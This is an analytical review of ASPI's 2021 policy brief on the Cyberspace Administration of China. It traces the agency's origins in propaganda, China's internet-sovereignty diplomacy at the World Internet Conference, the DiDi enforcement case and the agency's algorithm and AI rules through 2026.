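# "China's cyber vision": the 2021 ASPI report on the Cyberspace Administration of China

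## The report and the agency it describes

*China's cyber vision* is a policy brief by Nathan Attrill and Audrey Fritz about the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the agency that regulates the internet in China. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a government-funded think tank in Canberra, published it in November 2021 as Policy Brief 52/2021. Attrill and Fritz's two main claims are that the CAC grew out of the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda system and that it is now trying to win other countries over to the party's view of how the internet should be run.

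An older dispute about who should make the internet's rules underlies the second claim. In multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups make them together. ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates domain names, works this way, with governments, engineers and internet users all advising its board. In multilateral governance, only governments make the rules, usually through the United Nations, and companies and campaign groups have no vote of their own. Beijing prefers the multilateral model. It also defends internet sovereignty, the claim that each state has the right to govern the internet within its territory as it chooses.

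### How the brief came about

The brief belongs to a larger ASPI project that began under Alex Joske, an analyst of Chinese influence operations. Joske worked at ASPI on the Chinese Communist Party's global influence and its efforts to obtain foreign technology, according to *Alex Joske* (2023), a biographical note from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Joske's first report there, in 2018, described how the party had placed thousands of military scientists in foreign universities.

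The US State Department gave US$140,000 to the wider project that included this brief. The funding is relevant because the United States has long backed the multistakeholder side of the dispute. It has no bearing on the accuracy of details such as dates and job titles, which anyone can check against Chinese documents.

Attrill and Fritz's main method is to trace officials who hold posts in several bodies at once. They explained why in *China's vision to shape global internet governance*, their 30 November 2021 summary for ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist. They wrote that the party has no single organ for foreign influence. Party, state and military agencies each do some of the work, so the way to understand how it fits together is to find the leaders who coordinate it.

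This is a sensible way to study institutions that publish little about themselves, because the Chinese press reports appointments even when it does not report minutes, budgets or staff lists. However, a shared official shows only that two bodies have a channel between them, not what passes through it. The method also depends on getting titles exactly right, and the brief gets them slightly wrong in two places in its central case.

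### From external propaganda to cyberspace

The agency descends from an office for "external propaganda", the party's term for publicity aimed at audiences abroad. The fullest short history of that bureaucracy is *Xi's centralisation of external propaganda*, from Sinopsis, a Czech research project on China. In 1990, while rebuilding its propaganda work after the Tiananmen crackdown, the party revived a small group on external propaganda. A year later it gave the group a government name, the State Council Information Office, after China's cabinet, the State Council. In 1993 the group became a standing office under the party's Central Committee, the Office of External Propaganda. It kept the government name for public use, so the State Council Information Office press conferences that foreign journalists attended were run by a party office.

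The State Council Information Office wrote white papers, oversaw foreign-language publishing and ran the government's dealings with the foreign press. It also came to guide online news and manage what the party called "Internet culture", work handled by two of its numbered bureaus. In May 2011 the State Council's general office turned this internet work into a State Internet Information Office within the Information Office.

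DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, lists the new office's original tasks: to unify several agencies' efforts to clean up the internet, manage online content and news, run the government's online propaganda, and punish websites that broke the rules. Its first director also headed the State Council Information Office and the Office of External Propaganda, and was a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department, which directs media, publishing and ideological work for the party. But Sinopsis notes that two of the deputy directors came from elsewhere, one a vice minister of public security and the other a vice minister of industry and information technology. At first the State Internet Information Office was little more than an extra name for existing staff, but it soon had its own full-time employees.

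The 2014 reorganization happened in stages. In February the party created a Central Leading Group for Cybersecurity and Informatization. Leading groups are committees of senior officials that coordinate ministries whose work overlaps. Xi Jinping chaired this one, with the premier, Li Keqiang, and the party's propaganda chief, Liu Yunshan, as vice chairs. The State Internet Information Office, which had been a sub-office of a propaganda organ, became the group's secretariat.

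In March the Central Committee abolished the Office of External Propaganda and merged what was left of it into the Central Propaganda Department. It made no public announcement, and some six years later Sinopsis found that most foreign scholarship still did not reflect the change. The officials who dealt with the foreign press joined the Propaganda Department and kept the State Council Information Office name, while the internet side went to Xi's leading group. Attrill and Fritz are right that the agency has its roots in external propaganda, but it left that office just as the rest of the office was moving closer to the Propaganda Department.

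The last step came on 26 August, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the one-sentence *Notice Concerning Empowering the Cyberspace Administration of China* (2014). The notice made the "re-established" agency responsible for managing internet content nationwide and for enforcing the rules. The agency kept its Chinese name, but officials began to call it the Cyberspace Administration of China in English.

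The brief's first mistake is to date the agency to 2013, for which Attrill and Fritz cite the August 2014 notice. Other accounts disagree with each other, but none gives 2013. The US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021), a profile for American companies, gives 2011. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *New office to regulate Internet content in China* (2014) that the office dated from "earlier this year". DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization*, a March 2018 analysis that Attrill and Fritz cite, also gives 2014.

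Both dates are defensible, since the office and its Chinese name date from 2011 and the agency took roughly its present form in 2014. The mistake doesn't weaken the brief's argument. If anything, the earlier date would have strengthened it, because the agency spent nearly three years inside the external propaganda bureaucracy before Xi's leading group took it over.

The party raised the agency's standing again in March 2018. Under the CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018), the leading group became the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the party body that now sets internet policy, and the agency became the Commission's office. Leading groups are often temporary, and DigiChina's 2018 analysis describes one whose members met irregularly and whose secretariat lacked money, borrowed staff from the ministries and fought with them over jurisdiction.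 A commission was likely to be permanent and better funded. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also handed the agency a technical centre that develops tools for the "Great Firewall", the system that blocks foreign websites. But the ministries kept many responsibilities, with the police still pursuing cybercrime and the industry ministry still overseeing telecommunications networks.

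By April 2021, a few months before the brief appeared, the US-China Business Council had listed fourteen bureaus in the agency. One supervised online news and another monitored public comment and could delete posts, while others handled network security, data, mobile networks and international cooperation. The agency also had affiliated bodies, including the centre that administers China's basic internet resources, a think tank, and a foundation that raises money for the agency's development projects.

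Attrill and Fritz add two associations that they call quasi-state, meaning formally outside the government but not independent of it. They also describe a pledge of self-discipline that a company must sign to get a licence to provide content online. The pledge is formally a promise by the industry to police itself, but it is effectively compulsory for any company that wants the licence.

This detail matters to the dispute over governance because the multistakeholder model assumes that an industry association can speak for its industry, and against the government if need be. If the association is quasi-state, including it may simply give the government a second representative.

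### One institution, two nameplates

Chinese officials describe the arrangement behind all these names as "one institution, two nameplates". A single set of staff uses a party name for some purposes and a state name for others.

The practice of giving one institution two names is common. The CCP Central Committee's 2018 plan merges the Central Party School and the National Academy of Governance into a single institution with two names. It also puts the Central Propaganda Department in charge of regulating cinema and has it use the name China Film Administration when dealing with outsiders. DigiChina reports that the State Council also gave the CAC two names on 22 March 2018 and listed it among the institutions directly under the party's Central Committee.

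The agency's party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Its state name in Chinese is still the State Internet Information Office, which is officially rendered in English as "Cyberspace Administration of China". The agency uses the state name when it issues rules, fines a company or meets foreign officials. But the party name comes first when the two appear together, and the banner on the agency's website alternates between the party name with a hammer and sickle and the state name with the State Council's emblem. It is harder to say whether this arrangement makes the agency answerable to the law in the way that a ministry is.

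A recent appointment shows how the agency uses its party and state names. Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) reported on 20 September that the cabinet had made Zhang Yongjun a deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China, replacing Niu Yibing. The announcement does not indicate that the agency is a party institution. On 5 November Zhang chaired an internal meeting about the latest plenum of the Central Committee. The agency's own account, *中央网信办召开全国网信系统学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神宣讲活动视频动员会* (2026), gives Zhang two titles for the same job, listing deputy director of the Commission's office first and deputy director of the State Internet Information Office second.

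The same arrangement helps explain the brief's most important evidence, the career of Zhuang Rongwen, who has run the agency since August 2018. Attrill and Fritz list three posts for him: deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department, director of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and director of the State Internet Information Office. The second is the brief's other slip, because Zhuang directs the Commission's office. According to DigiChina, official reports of an April 2018 conference made clear that Xi chairs the Commission itself. The slip matters because the study relies on tracing posts, and this one puts the head of the secretariat in charge of the body that gives the secretariat its orders.

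With that corrected, the list still holds five years later. On 1 December 2026 the agency's website republished *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (Zhuang 2026), an article on governing the online environment from the party journal *Qiushi*. The introduction lists Zhuang's posts, in order, as deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department, director of the Commission's office and director of the State Internet Information Office.

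Two of the CAC head's three posts belong to a single institution with two names, so anyone who runs the CAC will hold both. Only the third post, in the Propaganda Department, shows a connection to another institution.

The link extends beyond Zhuang. The first director, in 2011, was also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. DigiChina noted in 2018 that Zhuang's two immediate predecessors, Lu Wei and Xu Lin, had come up through the propaganda system. Xu went on to direct the State Council Information Office, which by then was a name the Propaganda Department itself used. A smaller sign of the link is that the head of the party's discipline inspection team for the Central Propaganda Department attended the November 2026 meeting, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's account.

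## The report's argument and how it was received

Attrill and Fritz use the agency's ties to the Propaganda Department to support a larger claim about what the agency is for. In outline, they argue:

1. The Communist Party fears that information it does not control could end its rule.
2. Information crosses borders, so the party also needs to influence the internet's rules outside China.
3. China cannot set those rules alone, so it must win the consent of other governments.
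4. It offers them two ideas, "internet sovereignty" and a "community of common destiny for cyberspace", and promotes both at the World Internet Conference (WIC), an annual meeting in the town of Wuzhen since 2014.

"China's cyber vision" concludes that Beijing wants its system of internet control to become a model for other countries. The report's premises are mostly sound, but they support a more modest conclusion.

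### From fear at home to rules abroad

Xi Jinping has since voiced the fear of uncontrolled information plainly, telling a Politburo study session on 28 November 2025 that if the party could not pass the test of the internet, it could not pass the test of long-term rule. He added that this was no exaggeration. Zhuang Rongwen quotes the remark twice in the *Qiushi* article that the Cyberspace Administration of China republished in December 2026.

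Military writers had made the connection years before. McKune and Ahmed (2018), in *The Contestation and Shaping of Cyber Norms Through China's Internet Sovereignty Agenda*, cite Ye Zheng, a scholar affiliated with the People's Liberation Army. Ye warned in 2015 that a state that gave up internet sovereignty would lose control of public opinion and face serious unrest.

This fear does not obviously explain why the party cares about rules in other countries, since China already has a firewall and can keep information out without anyone else's agreement. Attrill and Fritz argue in The Strategist that the party ultimately wants the internet outside its jurisdiction to adapt to the party's priorities in economic development, national security and "social management", which roughly means keeping society under control. They add that in a 2015 speech Xi called the internet a powerful tool for social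 governance. If they mean his speech in Wuzhen that December, the closest line in the official English version is that information technology has "opened new horizons of state governance", which is not about the internet in other countries.

Zhuang's article only partly supports the report's argument. He sees a threat from abroad, since he wants China to respond to "cognitive warfare" online and to take the initiative in the international struggle over public opinion. But he proposes better publicity and joint action against cross-border crime as remedies, and mentions neither internet sovereignty nor the WIC. Because his article is about online content within China, these omissions are not conclusive evidence against the report.

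The claim that China needs other governments' consent is easier to defend. China, Russia and their partners in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a regional security body, submitted a code of conduct for information security to the UN General Assembly in 2011 and again in 2015. Other states contested it, and McKune and Ahmed suggest that China may have turned to the WIC as a result. They also find that after 2013, Chinese writers on the subject began to argue that China should join forces with developing countries. Most internet users live in those countries, while the United States and Europe built the core infrastructure and still largely control it.

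Attrill and Fritz place all this under the party's aim of becoming a "cyber superpower", which they say requires technological self-reliance as well as agreement abroad. Triolo and Webster, in *China's Strategic Thinking on Building Power in Cyberspace*, note that the Chinese phrase, *wangluo qiangguo*, can also mean building China into a national power in cyberspace. The translation matters because "superpower" suggests power over other countries, whereas a "national power in cyberspace" might simply have good networks and make its own chips. Xi's usage also includes control of content at home. At the November 2025 session, he called governing the online environment an important task in building a *wangluo qiangguo*.

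### Two ideas for other governments

The State Council Information Office introduced the term "internet sovereignty" in a June 2010 white paper, according to China Media Project's *Internet sovereignty* (2015). *White paper on the Internet in China* (2010), the text carried by Xinhua, states that the internet within Chinese territory is under Chinese sovereignty and that others should respect that.

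The Internet Governance Project's *Reading tea leaves* (2010) said on the day of publication that it would be hard to find a government that disagreed. Wuhan University's *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020), by Chinese scholars, makes the same point and quotes a 2003 UN summit, which called policy authority over the internet "the sovereign right of States".

The disagreement is about what sovereignty covers. The white paper makes its claim in a chapter on internet security, much of which deals with hacking, viruses and fraud. But the chapter also lists speech that Chinese law forbids, including speech that subverts state power, damages the state's honour, spreads rumours or propagates "superstitious ideas". The white paper allows the free flow of information only if the flow is "safe". A foreign government that agreed to respect China's internet security in this sense would be agreeing to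 respect its censorship.

Five years later, Xi (2015), in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, the official English text of his Wuzhen speech, put "respect for cyber sovereignty" first among four principles, ahead of peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order. He said that every country has the right to choose its own path of development, model of regulation and public policies for the internet, and that no country should seek "cyber hegemony" or interfere in another's internal affairs.

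In the same speech, Xi called on countries to build a "community of shared future in cyberspace", which Attrill and Fritz translate as "community of common destiny". He did not define the phrase but attached five proposals to it: more infrastructure, cultural exchange, a stronger digital economy, better security and a fairer system of governance. Much of this is ordinary development policy, such as his promise that broadband would reach nearly every Chinese village by 2020. The conference's organizers later called the vision a "permanent theme" of the meeting, in a document published as China Daily's *Jointly Build a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace* (2019).

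The governance proposal is the one that matters for Attrill and Fritz's argument, and its wording is ambiguous. Xi asked for "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation" and gave companies, engineers, non-governmental institutions and individual citizens a role, which sounds close to the multistakeholder model. But he named only countries as the ones who should "study and formulate" the rules. This can be read to mean that the other parties may take part in the discussion while governments make the decisions.

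The fullest definition comes from the 2020 paper, which Wuhan University wrote with two research institutes. The paper defines sovereignty in cyberspace as a state's supremacy and independence over the infrastructure, organizations, behaviour, data and information in its territory. From this it derives rights to choose policies without outside interference, to take an equal part in writing international rules, to legislate and enforce the law, and to defend networks. It also claims jurisdiction over some activities abroad that have a "genuine and substantial connection" with the state. According to the paper, none of this means sealing off the internet or breaking it up.

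They cite laws as different as Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law, which forbids "distorting historical facts" online, and the European Union's privacy regulation. This breadth is useful to Beijing because it puts Chinese censorship in the same category as European data protection. But it also suggests that accepting sovereignty, as its Chinese advocates define it, doesn't commit a country to China's own system.

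### The conference in Wuzhen, 2014 to 2021

About a thousand people came to the first World Internet Conference in November 2014 and mostly heard talks about 5G, big data and economic growth. A writer for the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, nevertheless calls it the "soft launch" of China's international strategy on internet governance.

The main evidence for that reading comes from the last night, when the organizers slipped a nine-point draft "Wuzhen Declaration" under guests' hotel room doors at about 11pm and asked for any changes by 8am, according to Silicon Republic's *China slides internet declaration under conference attendees hotel room doors*. The second point called on countries to respect each other's internet sovereignty and not to use "technological strengths" to violate it. Many guests had already left. The attempt failed and the organizers issued no communiqué,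 according to The China Project's *Global internet leaders kiss the ring in Wuzhen* (2017).

The episode shows the organizers' aims and how badly they pursued them. In DigiChina's *China's World Internet Conference Struggles to Live Up to Its Name* (2018), which Attrill and Fritz cite, Paul Triolo wrote that the draft was much closer to the official Chinese line than to any compromise, and that it might have ruined the conference's chances of real international engagement from the start.

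Good evidence supports Attrill and Fritz's claim that officials from China's cyber policy system run the event. The CAC hosted it, and CAC directors, who have ties to the propaganda system, have been prominent there. In 2017 the party also sent its chief ideologue, Wang Huning, to speak at the opening.

The official record of the conference has not always been reliable either. In 2015 Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, told the audience that the idea of a government controlling what its people know would become "completely antiquated". McKune and Ahmed recount that in the Chinese version on the conference website, he seemed to say that governments could usefully analyse people's communications.

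By 2021 the agency was using the conference to discuss specific areas of law. On 26 September it organized a forum on data governance and personal information protection with the Cybersecurity Association of China, which had helped release the 2020 sovereignty paper. The aims stated in the programme included helping to improve "global data governance rules and order" (World Internet Conference, 2021).

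A day later Wuhan University launched a third version of that paper at another forum. More than fifty experts took part, including some from UN bodies and others from countries such as the United States, Britain and Germany, according to Wuhan University's *World Internet Conference Sub-Forum Released "Cyber Sovereignty"* (2021). Their attendance shows that the idea had an audience, but not that they endorsed the paper.

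Western governments mostly avoided sending senior officials. Triolo reported in DigiChina that the United States had sent junior embassy staff and the European Commission mid-level officials, who took detailed notes. Russia and the Central Asian states sent much more senior people. The seven leaders whom Xi greeted by name at the 2015 meeting were one president, four prime ministers and two deputy prime ministers. They included Russia's Dmitry Medvedev and the deputy prime minister of Tonga, so McKune and Ahmed's count of seven heads of state, all from Central and South Asia, is not quite right.

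Western companies were keener than their governments to attend China's World Internet Conference. The heads of Apple, Google and Cisco all went in 2017, presumably because they wanted access to the Chinese market, so their attendance is weak evidence that they supported internet sovereignty.

In the same year, China did get seven governments, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Serbia and Thailand, to sign a document at a hastily arranged press conference, but according to Triolo it was a vague pledge to support better connections and the free flow of data. McKune and Ahmed concluded in 2018 that this effort to reform internet governance, officially called the "Wuzhen Process", had yet to gain wide support abroad. Attrill and Fritz credit the agency in their subtitle with "building a new consensus", but the WIC's record up to 2021 is better evidence that China tried to build one than that it succeeded.

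### Accepting China's model or copying it

Attrill and Fritz conclude that Beijing wants other states to follow China's model. This is compatible with Xi's principle that each state may choose its own, since a government can respect other states' choices and still hope to influence them. But the principle alone is not evidence that Beijing hopes to do so.

Beijing might want other governments to leave its internet alone, governments to have the last word on international rules, or other countries to control their citizens' internet use as China does. The white paper, Xi's speech and the draft declaration are good evidence of the first aim, and the speech and the UN code of conduct are good evidence of the second. The second aim would affect everyone, because a country that prefers the multistakeholder model cannot keep it for the global internet if most other governments abandon it.

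There is much less evidence for copying. In The Strategist, Attrill and Fritz quote Xi's offer of "Chinese solutions for global internet development and governance", but the offer does not show that other countries have adopted them. They also write that China shows other states how to use the internet to repress dissent. Examples of this would be relevant evidence, but the article gives none.

McKune and Ahmed cite an exercise the Shanghai Cooperation Organization held in the Chinese city of Xiamen in 2015, in which officials from the member states found extremist posts, identified the people behind them and arrested them. They also cite Meiya Pico, a Chinese digital forensics company that says it has given training in all six of the organization's founding states.

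This is evidence that methods of control have spread, but it comes from a security organization and its counter-terrorism unit, not from the CAC or the WIC. Influence also does not run only outward from China. Russia's requirement that companies store personal data inside the country took effect in 2015, nearly two years before China's.

A better argument for Attrill and Fritz's conclusion starts from the duties that Chinese scholars attach to sovereignty. In the 2020 paper, Wuhan University and its partners say that no state should knowingly let its territory, or data under its government's control, be used for online activities that undermine another country's security or interests. Few governments would object if this meant only hacking, but the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization agreed in 2009 on a much wider idea of the threat. It includes information harmful to another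 state's "spiritual, moral and cultural environment", whether it comes from a government or a private person. If the duty covers this kind of information too, a country that lets Chinese dissidents run a website could be failing in its duty to China.

The rule in international law is much narrower. As McKune and Ahmed explain, the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that intervention in another state's affairs is unlawful when it uses coercion, and the rule applies to the actions of states, not the writing of private critics. China has also broken its own principle. Researchers found that it had used a tool located alongside the Great Firewall to insert malicious content into the web traffic of users abroad.

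Under the wider reading of the duty, foreign governments would have to restrict speech for Beijing's benefit even if they did not adopt China's system at home. This comes close to Attrill and Fritz's claim that the party wants the internet elsewhere to adapt to its priorities. It is still an inference from two texts, and the 2020 paper does not make it.

### Advice and reception

Attrill and Fritz advise countries that attend the WIC, or work with China on internet development, to be "vigilant" because China's policy system is so opaque, but they do not tell governments to boycott the WIC. They also say governments should consider what information countries such as China ought to share or control.

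Their advice is sensible but not very specific. They warn in The Strategist that Xi's proposals would give China access to international mechanisms for "controlling and monitoring cyberspace", but do not name any, so governments can't easily tell what to refuse. There is also a case for attending the WIC. Triolo reported that at its annual closed session on cybersecurity policy, a senior CAC official listened to foreign companies and governments and gave them some idea of the agency's thinking. The European officials who took notes and reported back were arguably already following the advice.

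Most coverage of the brief came from the technology and defence trade press, which tended to make its claims stronger. TechRadar's headline, *China wants to export its Great Firewall to other countries*, was about exporting a censorship system, while the brief's argument was about international norms. The article is otherwise a fair summary. It repeats a report in The Register, a technology news site, that Elon Musk and the heads of Cisco and Qualcomm were among the WIC's speakers that year. The TechRadar article also lists Google and Meta among the sponsors of the ASPI centre that produced the brief. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject because China blocks their main services.

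Defence Connect's *China's plan to 'co-opt' the internet* presented the matter as a "new strategy", although the main ideas dated from 2010 and 2015.

Policy specialists discussed the report in more detail. EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, held an online session on *China's cyber vision* with Fritz, her ASPI colleague Samantha Hoffman and Filip Jirouš, an independent China analyst. Dennis Broeders, a professor at Leiden University, moderated. They discussed the agency's relationship with the propaganda system, its dealings with the Chinese diaspora and the party's notion of "political security". Two of the three speakers worked for ASPI, which had published the report, so the session was more an explanation of its argument than an independent test of it.

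## Is the agency a propaganda office or a regulator?

Attrill and Fritz stress the CAC's origins in propaganda and call it the administrative organ of the Central Committee's cyber policies. Their description is accurate but covers little of what the agency does with its powers. Two other accounts, one of them a source for the brief, emphasize other aspects of the agency.

Sinopsis, on which Attrill and Fritz rely for the agency's history, suggests that the party built a separate system for internet policy in 2014 because the subject involved security and other agencies as well as propaganda, and they needed coordinating. In 2015 some officials who had come from the old external propaganda office's internet bureau, including a deputy director, left the CAC for other posts. Sinopsis cautions that calling the personnel changes around the reform a purge would be speculation. But a centre that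 had helped to train propaganda officials moved to the CAC the same year, though it now trains only people who work on internet affairs.

The departures loosened the agency's tie to external propaganda much more than its tie to the Central Propaganda Department, where its director still holds a post. Attrill and Fritz's argument is about influence abroad, so the tie to external propaganda, the weaker of the two, would support it more.

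In the August 2022 DigiChina study, Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, concluded that the CAC is a party body that often makes rules as a regulator would, but without a regulator's openness or avenues of appeal. This is the most useful of the three interpretations because anyone can check it against statutes and cases.

### A party body that makes law

State Council agencies may issue legally binding "departmental rules". The CAC has issued such rules since 2017, and it often publishes drafts and allows thirty days for comment, as those agencies must. But the State Council made clear in 2018 that the CAC was not part of its system. The laws that give the CAC its powers also mention it alongside "State Council departments" rather than "other State Council departments", which suggests that it is not one of them.

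Horsley therefore asked what kind of rules the CAC issued, if not departmental rules. The legislature partly answered this in March 2023, when it amended the Legislation Law to let "institutions prescribed by law" issue departmental rules too. The amendment gives the CAC's rules a firmer legal basis but does not make the agency part of the government.

The agency's lack of openness is a bigger problem. Horsley found in 2022 that the CAC did not publish its budget, its organizational structure or the annual information disclosure report required of government agencies, even though one of its deputy directors sat on the national group for open government. The Supreme People's Court had held in 2018 that party organizations generally need not disclose their information. The State Council then advised that a joint party and state body should count as an administrative organ when it performs legal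 duties in its own name. Some merged bodies kept publishing annual reports after that, but the CAC did not.

Courts have not settled whether anyone can sue the CAC. In 2019 a court ruled that its Harbin counterpart could not be sued because it was not an administrative organ. A year later the Shanghai counterpart seems to have accepted that it could be sued, and won on other grounds. Horsley found no case against the central agency. The agency's website offered the public two remedies, a complaint about breaches of party discipline or a letter to the director's mailbox.

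The CAC has since closed one of the gaps Horsley listed. In 2022, its published enforcement procedures covered only online content, but new procedures, in force since June 2023, also cover cybersecurity and personal data.

### The DiDi case

DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company, raised US$4.4 billion on the New York Stock Exchange on 30 June 2021. On 2 July, the CAC announced its first cybersecurity review, of DiDi, and barred the company from registering new users. App stores removed 26 of DiDi's apps that month, the South China Morning Post reported.

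It is unclear which law allowed this. Under the rules then in force, reviews covered purchases of network products and services that might endanger security, and a share sale in New York did not need Chinese approval. The CAC did not propose a rule on foreign listings until 10 July, eight days after it opened the review. Its draft revision would require a review before certain companies that held personal information on more than a million people could list abroad.

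The existing rules allowed 45 days for a review, or about three and a half months in a contested case. The DiDi review took more than a year, during which the company lost half its market value and announced it would leave the New York exchange. On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined DiDi 8.026 billion yuan (US$1.2 billion) and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan each.

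An unnamed official explained the decision in answers to journalists, which Webster (2022) translated in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*. The official listed sixteen violations involving 64.7 billion pieces of personal information. DiDi had taken nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, collected 107 million pieces of facial recognition data from passengers and stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers without encryption. The review had also found data handling that seriously affected national security, and evidence that DiDi had only pretended to obey its regulators. The official gave no details of either finding, citing national security, and did not mention the New York listing.

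The size of the fine suggests that it was based mainly on the Personal Information Protection Law. According to Morgan Lewis (2022), an American law firm, the fine was more than 4% of DiDi's annual revenue, close to that law's 5% maximum. Mingli Shi noted in DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022) that the two security laws cited in the decision have much lower maximum fines. The CAC did not explain how a cybersecurity review had become a privacy case.

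Shi also objected that the CAC had applied the law retroactively, since it took effect only in November 2021. This is partly right. The CAC said that the violations began in June 2015 and were still going on, so the new law did apply to the last few months of them. But the CAC did not publish its calculation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fine covered only those months or all seven years.

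The other objection was that the CAC signed the DiDi decision alone, although the privacy law lets it coordinate enforcement and leaves the enforcement itself to State Council departments. Horsley describes the agency's role under the same law as planning, coordination and "supervision", which could more easily include imposing a fine. A court could have decided between these readings if DiDi had been able and willing to sue.

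Horsley's most telling comparison is with Alibaba, the online retailer. When the State Administration for Market Regulation, an ordinary government agency, imposed a record antitrust fine on Alibaba, it published a detailed decision that other companies could study. The CAC withheld its full decision on DiDi. Two other companies that it put under review in the same month as DiDi announced in short statements that they had corrected problems, but did not specify them.

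Nothing in the published findings against DiDi concerns what people in China read or say. Officials may have worried about the security of the data, or wanted to punish a company that had reportedly ignored a request to postpone its listing. Horsley leans towards the political explanation because of the long delay and the secrecy. Either way, describing the CAC as a propaganda office does not explain its largest case. The Sinopsis account, which stresses security, fits the case better.

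### Content, data and algorithms

Control of content is the CAC's oldest power. The State Council confirmed it in 2014, and the Cybersecurity Law made it statutory two years later. The agency licenses online news services and orders platforms to remove material. Zhuang reports in the December 2026 article republished by the CAC that more than sixty clean-up campaigns between 2021 and 2025 removed 828 million items of "illegal and undesirable" information and dealt with 170 million accounts.

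*PRC Net Censors Took Down 828 Million Items* (Cowhig, 2026), a translation of the article, presents the figure as a measure of censorship. Some of the removals certainly were censorship, but Zhuang's examples of the campaigns' targets include cyberbullying, harm to children and malicious stories about companies. The article gives no breakdown, so the total could be mostly spam or mostly political speech.

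The agency's power over data came later and caused more conflict. The Cybersecurity Law put the CAC in charge of coordinating security work among the ministries. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University told Kuo (2023, *In a League of Its Own*) that the agency then fought the Ministry of Public Security over data protection for years, so few regulations came out. Two 2021 laws were meant partly to end the dispute. The Data Security Law gave the CAC a say over exports of important data, and the Personal Information Protection Law gave it the coordinating role that became contentious in the DiDi case.

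Companies found the CAC's first rules on data exports very burdensome, and by late 2023 the agency was revising them. Regulators elsewhere behave the same way, and this has little to do with propaganda.

Attrill and Fritz touch on content and data but do not discuss rules on algorithms, mostly because of timing. The CAC had published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, but the final rules took effect four months after the brief appeared. Since then the agency has issued a series of rules on algorithms, always with other departments.

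| Subject of the rules | In force | Issued by the CAC with | Main duties of companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Industry and public security ministries, market regulator | Let users turn off personalized recommendations; do not use algorithms to set unfair prices |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Industry and public security ministries | Label content that could mislead people |
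| Generative AI | August 2023 | Six bodies, including the education, science and public security ministries | Uphold "core socialist values"; use lawful training data |
| Labels for AI-generated content | September 2025 | Industry and public security ministries, broadcasting regulator | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata |
| Human-like AI | July 2026 | Planning commission, industry and public security ministries, market regulator | Do not encourage emotional dependence; protect children |

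Some of these duties resemble European Union rules, such as the Digital Services Act's requirement that the largest platforms offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling. It is difficult to see what a propaganda official would gain from letting users turn recommendations off or from banning companies from charging loyal customers more.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) history in propaganda shows in which services it regulates most closely. Under its rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, a company must register its algorithm if the service has "public opinion attributes" or a capacity for "social mobilization". Its generative AI rules use the same test. A regulator concerned mainly with consumers would more likely have based the test on the number of users or the harm a product could do. Creemers writes that the CAC interpreted its power over online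 content to include recommending and generating content with AI. Its history in propaganda is therefore part of the reason that it, rather than the industry ministry, became China's main AI regulator.

### How the 2026 rules came about

The rules on human-like AI apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking, such as AI companions. These rules are a good test of how the CAC works now because the draft and the main provisions of the final version are public.

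The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) drafted rules for products that interact emotionally with people in its own name, and opened them for comment from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, a period of 30 days. The final rules, which the CAC and its partners issued on 10 April 2026 as Order No. 21, apply only to services that offer "sustained" emotional interaction. This change narrowed the rules in a way that companies would have wanted, whether or not the comments led to it.

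The Cyberspace Administration of China's list of forbidden content begins with political material that endangers national security or honour, incites subversion or promotes separatism. The list then covers self-harm, verbal abuse, the extraction of private information and emotional manipulation. Providers may not flatter users to the point of damaging their real relationships.

However, the criteria for requiring a safety assessment have changed. Under the new rules, a service must submit one to the provincial cyberspace office if, among other cases, it has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* (张 and 蔡, 2026). The number of users thus at least partly replaces the "public opinion attributes" used in the earlier rules. The new rules also forbid companies to offer children virtual partners or relatives.

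The rules had an effect before they came into force. Ten days before the deadline, *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba had moved to disable the custom human-like agents in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. Enforcement of AI rules in general also became stricter during the year, largely because of the labelling requirements, according to *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026).

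The CAC has also drafted rules on "digital humans", meaning virtual presenters and similar characters, and ten departments jointly issued procedures for the ethical review of AI in April, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a law firm's guide by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026).

The CAC issued all five sets of rules in the table jointly with other bodies, and the Ministry of Public Security signed every one. Even the human-like AI rules, which the CAC drafted by itself, had five issuers, with the CAC named first. This is the coordinating role that Sinopsis described. However, the CAC signed the DiDi decision alone, perhaps because it shares power more readily over general rules than over a case the leadership cares about.

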